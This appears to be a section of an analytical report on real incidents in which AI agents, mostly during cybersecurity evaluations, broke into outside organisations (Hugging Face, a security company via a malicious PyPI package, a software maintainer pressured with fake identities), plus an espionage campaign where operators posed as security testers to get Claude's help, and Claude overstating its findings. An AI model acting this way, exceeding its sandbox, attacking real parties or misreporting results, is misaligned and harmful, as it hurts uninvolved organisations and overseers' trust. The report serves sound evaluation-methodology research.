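| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
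| 19 | An alert at OpenAI reveals other unexpected activity by its agents |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

The agents went from their first command on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They ran commands on 41 production workers, the programs that process uploaded datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. The damage to customers was much smaller. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists five customer datasets that the agents accessed, all apparently related to the benchmark tasks.

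The agents in this attack used 14 user credentials that were already public to upload datasets under other people's accounts. A malicious dataset then exploited two previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own data processing, which let the agents read files and run commands. After that, they mostly used credentials they found on the compromised machines and permissions that were broader than they should have been. An evaluator could have tested the two flaws by putting the data-processing program in a container, but testing the rest would have required the company's credentials, clusters and cloud accounts.

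Some internal barriers held. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for a single machine, but the cluster refused its requests for information about other machines and for stored secrets. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or published software.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the attack to a system that uses a language model to separate real threats from everyday noise in security signals. By the time the defenders detected the attack, the agents had reached several clusters. The company doesn't give the time of the first alert. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the response that weekend was slower than it should have been.

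OpenAI had earlier warnings but didn't recognise what they meant. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The alert on 19 July came six days after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face and concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own systems. Both companies therefore had working detection tools, and most of the delay came from deciding what an alert meant.

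When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that it could run on its own machines, and did in hours what would normally have taken days. Such blocking slows down defenders who want to use AI, as does the different obstacle that Chismon described. A company without a suitable model ready could have lost days.

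### A failed benchmark task and a successful intrusion

OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 per cent). These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident, so many of the agents were working on tasks they had little or no chance of solving as intended. For such a task, a correct grader would have recorded a failure while the agents were taking over another company's production machines.

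The Hugging Face incident is the clearest known case in which a low container score would have been misleading about a deployed system. Agents in a benchmark are normally isolated from one another, but these agents shared credentials, tools and results on a message board they had improvised. Most might have achieved nothing if each had worked alone. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), an independent review counted roughly 700 agents that attacked the company directly and about 1,200 that exchanged messages.

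The earlier calculations treat attempts as independent, so they are too optimistic about defence when agents share exploits. Once one agent finds a working exploit, every other agent can use it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every run on the Zero Energy network, ran commands on a Hugging Face production worker by reproducing an exploit that other agents had already used. The risk to a deployed system therefore depends on the best discovery any agent makes, but a benchmark that gives each agent a clean environment measures the average agent.

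OpenAI describes the incident as proof that agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments", though "hardened" may overstate Hugging Face's defences. The company runs a large service with its own security team, but after the intrusion it had to close two code-execution paths, introduce stricter controls on its clusters and improve its alerting. It also routinely processes files from strangers, which gives attackers an opening that a bank or a payroll company might not offer. The intrusion shows that a capable group of agents can defeat one real company's defences, but it is weaker evidence about companies with a smaller exposed surface.

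### Other evaluations that reached real organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on a search of 141,006 evaluation runs in which the company's models could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents, in which six runs had led to unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The agents were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

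The attacks were much simpler than the one on Hugging Face. In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one in four runs. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the third, a research model couldn't reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others. It then broke into one company's web application with credentials from an exposed debugging page and an SQL injection.

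The agent scanned 9,000 targets and broke into one, but it did not try to attack all of them, so 1 in 9,000 is not its success rate. The break-in does show how selection works in practice, because the average *q* across the targets may have been tiny, but the agent needed only one whose owner had left a debugging page open.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, without targeting anyone in particular. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that automatically downloads new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems. The model got in through a protective system, as with the firewalls and monitoring tools discussed earlier.

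Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April. The agents had not been told to avoid detection, so an attacker trying to stay hidden would presumably have found it even easier to go unnoticed. Most container tests have no defender, which was quite realistic for these two victims.

Anthropic's later assessment adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search missed because it overlooked a set of runs with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no further cases as serious. The first count was too low even though Anthropic had complete logs of its models' activity, which few victims of an attack have.

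In late July 2026, AISI had an incident during a test in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Another person suspected that the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within an hour.

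The 21 per cent is the share of runs in which the model tried something against an outside target, and the serious attempts all failed. AISI is unusual in publishing these failures along with the total number of runs. However, it warns that several attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped by alert people, not by a technical barrier. A container has no maintainer to deceive, so container tests cannot measure an agent's success at persuading one or how often people refuse.

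### Intrusions by people who used AI on purpose

The agents in those evaluations were trying to solve a test, but in September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them.

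Human operators chose the targets and persuaded Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for security firms running defensive tests. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the practical work. It scanned networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted through the data. The operators approved the important steps, such as starting an attack, using stolen credentials and making the final choice of what to take.

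In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw that let it send requests through the target's server, while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing Claude's plan. At that rate, one person could approve between 48 and 240 such attacks in an eight-hour day. The need for human review would limit the number of attacks far less than in the earlier example, where each stuck attack needed half an hour of help.

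The real limit was probably lower because of Claude's mistakes. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS made similar errors on the university network. Both cases involve models from 2025, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that by the following summer such errors no longer prevented a long operation.

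The group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available tools for scanning networks and cracking passwords. Stolen credentials were important once Claude was inside a network. Anthropic doesn't say whether the flaws that gave access were already public, so the campaign can't be matched to either CVE-Bench's one-day or zero-day setting.

An intrusion from May 2026 comes closer to a container test. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* relays an account from the security company Sysdig of an attacker who entered an internet-facing server through CVE-2026-39987, a published flaw in the programming tool Marimo. In what Sysdig described as an agent-led operation, the attacker then took two cloud credentials and used them to obtain a further key. Within an hour of the break-in, data was leaving a database. A container running Marimo could have tested the first step quite realistically,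 but with no cloud credentials to find, the test would have ended before reaching the database, which was the attacker's target. The account is second-hand, and it is hard to be certain from outside that an agent was in control.

### Which routes a container could have tested

| Case | What the attacker or tester used | What a single-service container could test |
|---|---|---|
| University network | Outdated software, weak passwords, open consoles, SQL injection | The outdated software and the SQL injection |
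| AISI's cloud platform | A chain of five steps based on a misconfiguration | Nothing beyond isolated steps |
| UK government code | New flaws in code and build systems | Flaws in the application itself |
| Hugging Face | Exposed credentials, new flaws, then stolen credentials | The flaws in the data-processing program |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Weak passwords, open pages, SQL injection, a malicious package | The SQL injection |
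| AISI's test incident | Fake identities and malicious code | Nothing |
| Espionage campaign | Flaws in exposed systems, then stolen credentials | The flaws, if someone had reproduced them |
| Marimo server | A published CVE, then stolen credentials | The CVE |

The table assumes a target like those in CVE-Bench, with strong passwords and one intended flaw.

In most of these cases a container could have tested one step, usually the first exploit, but it could seldom have tested how the attacker turned that step into something valuable. Stolen or exposed credentials appear in nearly every real intrusion on the list, whereas only the Marimo case clearly began with a published CVE. Vulnerabilities were the most common way in according to the breach statistics, but those statistics record only how the intruder first got in, and most of the credentials here were used later. The sample is also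 unusual, since three of the eight cases come from AI evaluations that went wrong.

A container score is still relevant to such attacks. If the agents had been unable to exploit Hugging Face's data-processing flaws, they would have needed another way into its production systems. A low *p* can therefore stop a long attack at the start, unless the attacker has a password or open page to use instead, as was the case on the university network and in most of Anthropic's incidents.

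### Why incidents don't add up to a success rate

Measuring how often attacks succeed requires counting the failures too. Victims seldom publicise attacks they blocked, and many never notice them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents attack 1,000 companies and break into 20. Half of the successful attacks become public, along with five of the 980 failures. Anyone counting the published cases would find 10 successes in 15 attacks, or 67 per cent, when the true rate is 2 per cent.

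Unreported successes cause an error in the other direction. The ten intrusions that stay secret in this example are probably the quietest, so the published cases will make agents look noisier and easier to catch than they are, and the total number of victims look too small. The same reports can therefore exaggerate an agent's chance of breaking into one target and understate the overall harm.

The espionage campaign is one of the few real attacks with a published number of targets. If "a handful" means four out of 30, the success rate was 13 per cent. With so few targets, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 31 per cent, and that range assumes the group picked its targets at random, which it did not. Anthropic also began banning accounts during its investigation, so some of the other 26 attacks may have been unfinished. MITRE's catalogue also gives a figure of about 30,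 but presumably took it from Anthropic.

Anthropic noticed that campaign because the attackers used its service, and it could not see how other companies' models were used. A group that runs a downloadable model on its own computers leaves no record with a provider, so the known cases will tend to involve commercial models even if attackers mostly use downloadable ones.

The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's disclosure and found attacks that were already months old. The cluster of announcements in July and August 2026 is partly due to this sudden searching, so it does not show that attacks suddenly increased.

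Outside reviewers can correct only some of this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on a total of six days that three researchers spent at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the whole intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems but not the warnings in June or OpenAI's discovery of the link. Information about how quickly the defenders reacted still comes mostly from the two companies.

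Authorised tests have complete records of failures, but each has covered one organisation or a small group that volunteered. Volunteers are probably better defended than average, or at least more confident in their defences. The tests also change the defences they are meant to measure. For example, the university's staff approved actions that their systems would otherwise have blocked.

AISI's staging copy suggests a better design, in which an owner could run the same agent many times against a full copy of its production system, with the automatic defences on, the responders unaware of the timing and every attempt recorded. A hundred runs at one company would still measure the success rate only at that company. To estimate a success rate of around 20 per cent to within five percentage points, evaluators would need about 250 randomly chosen organisations rather than volunteers.
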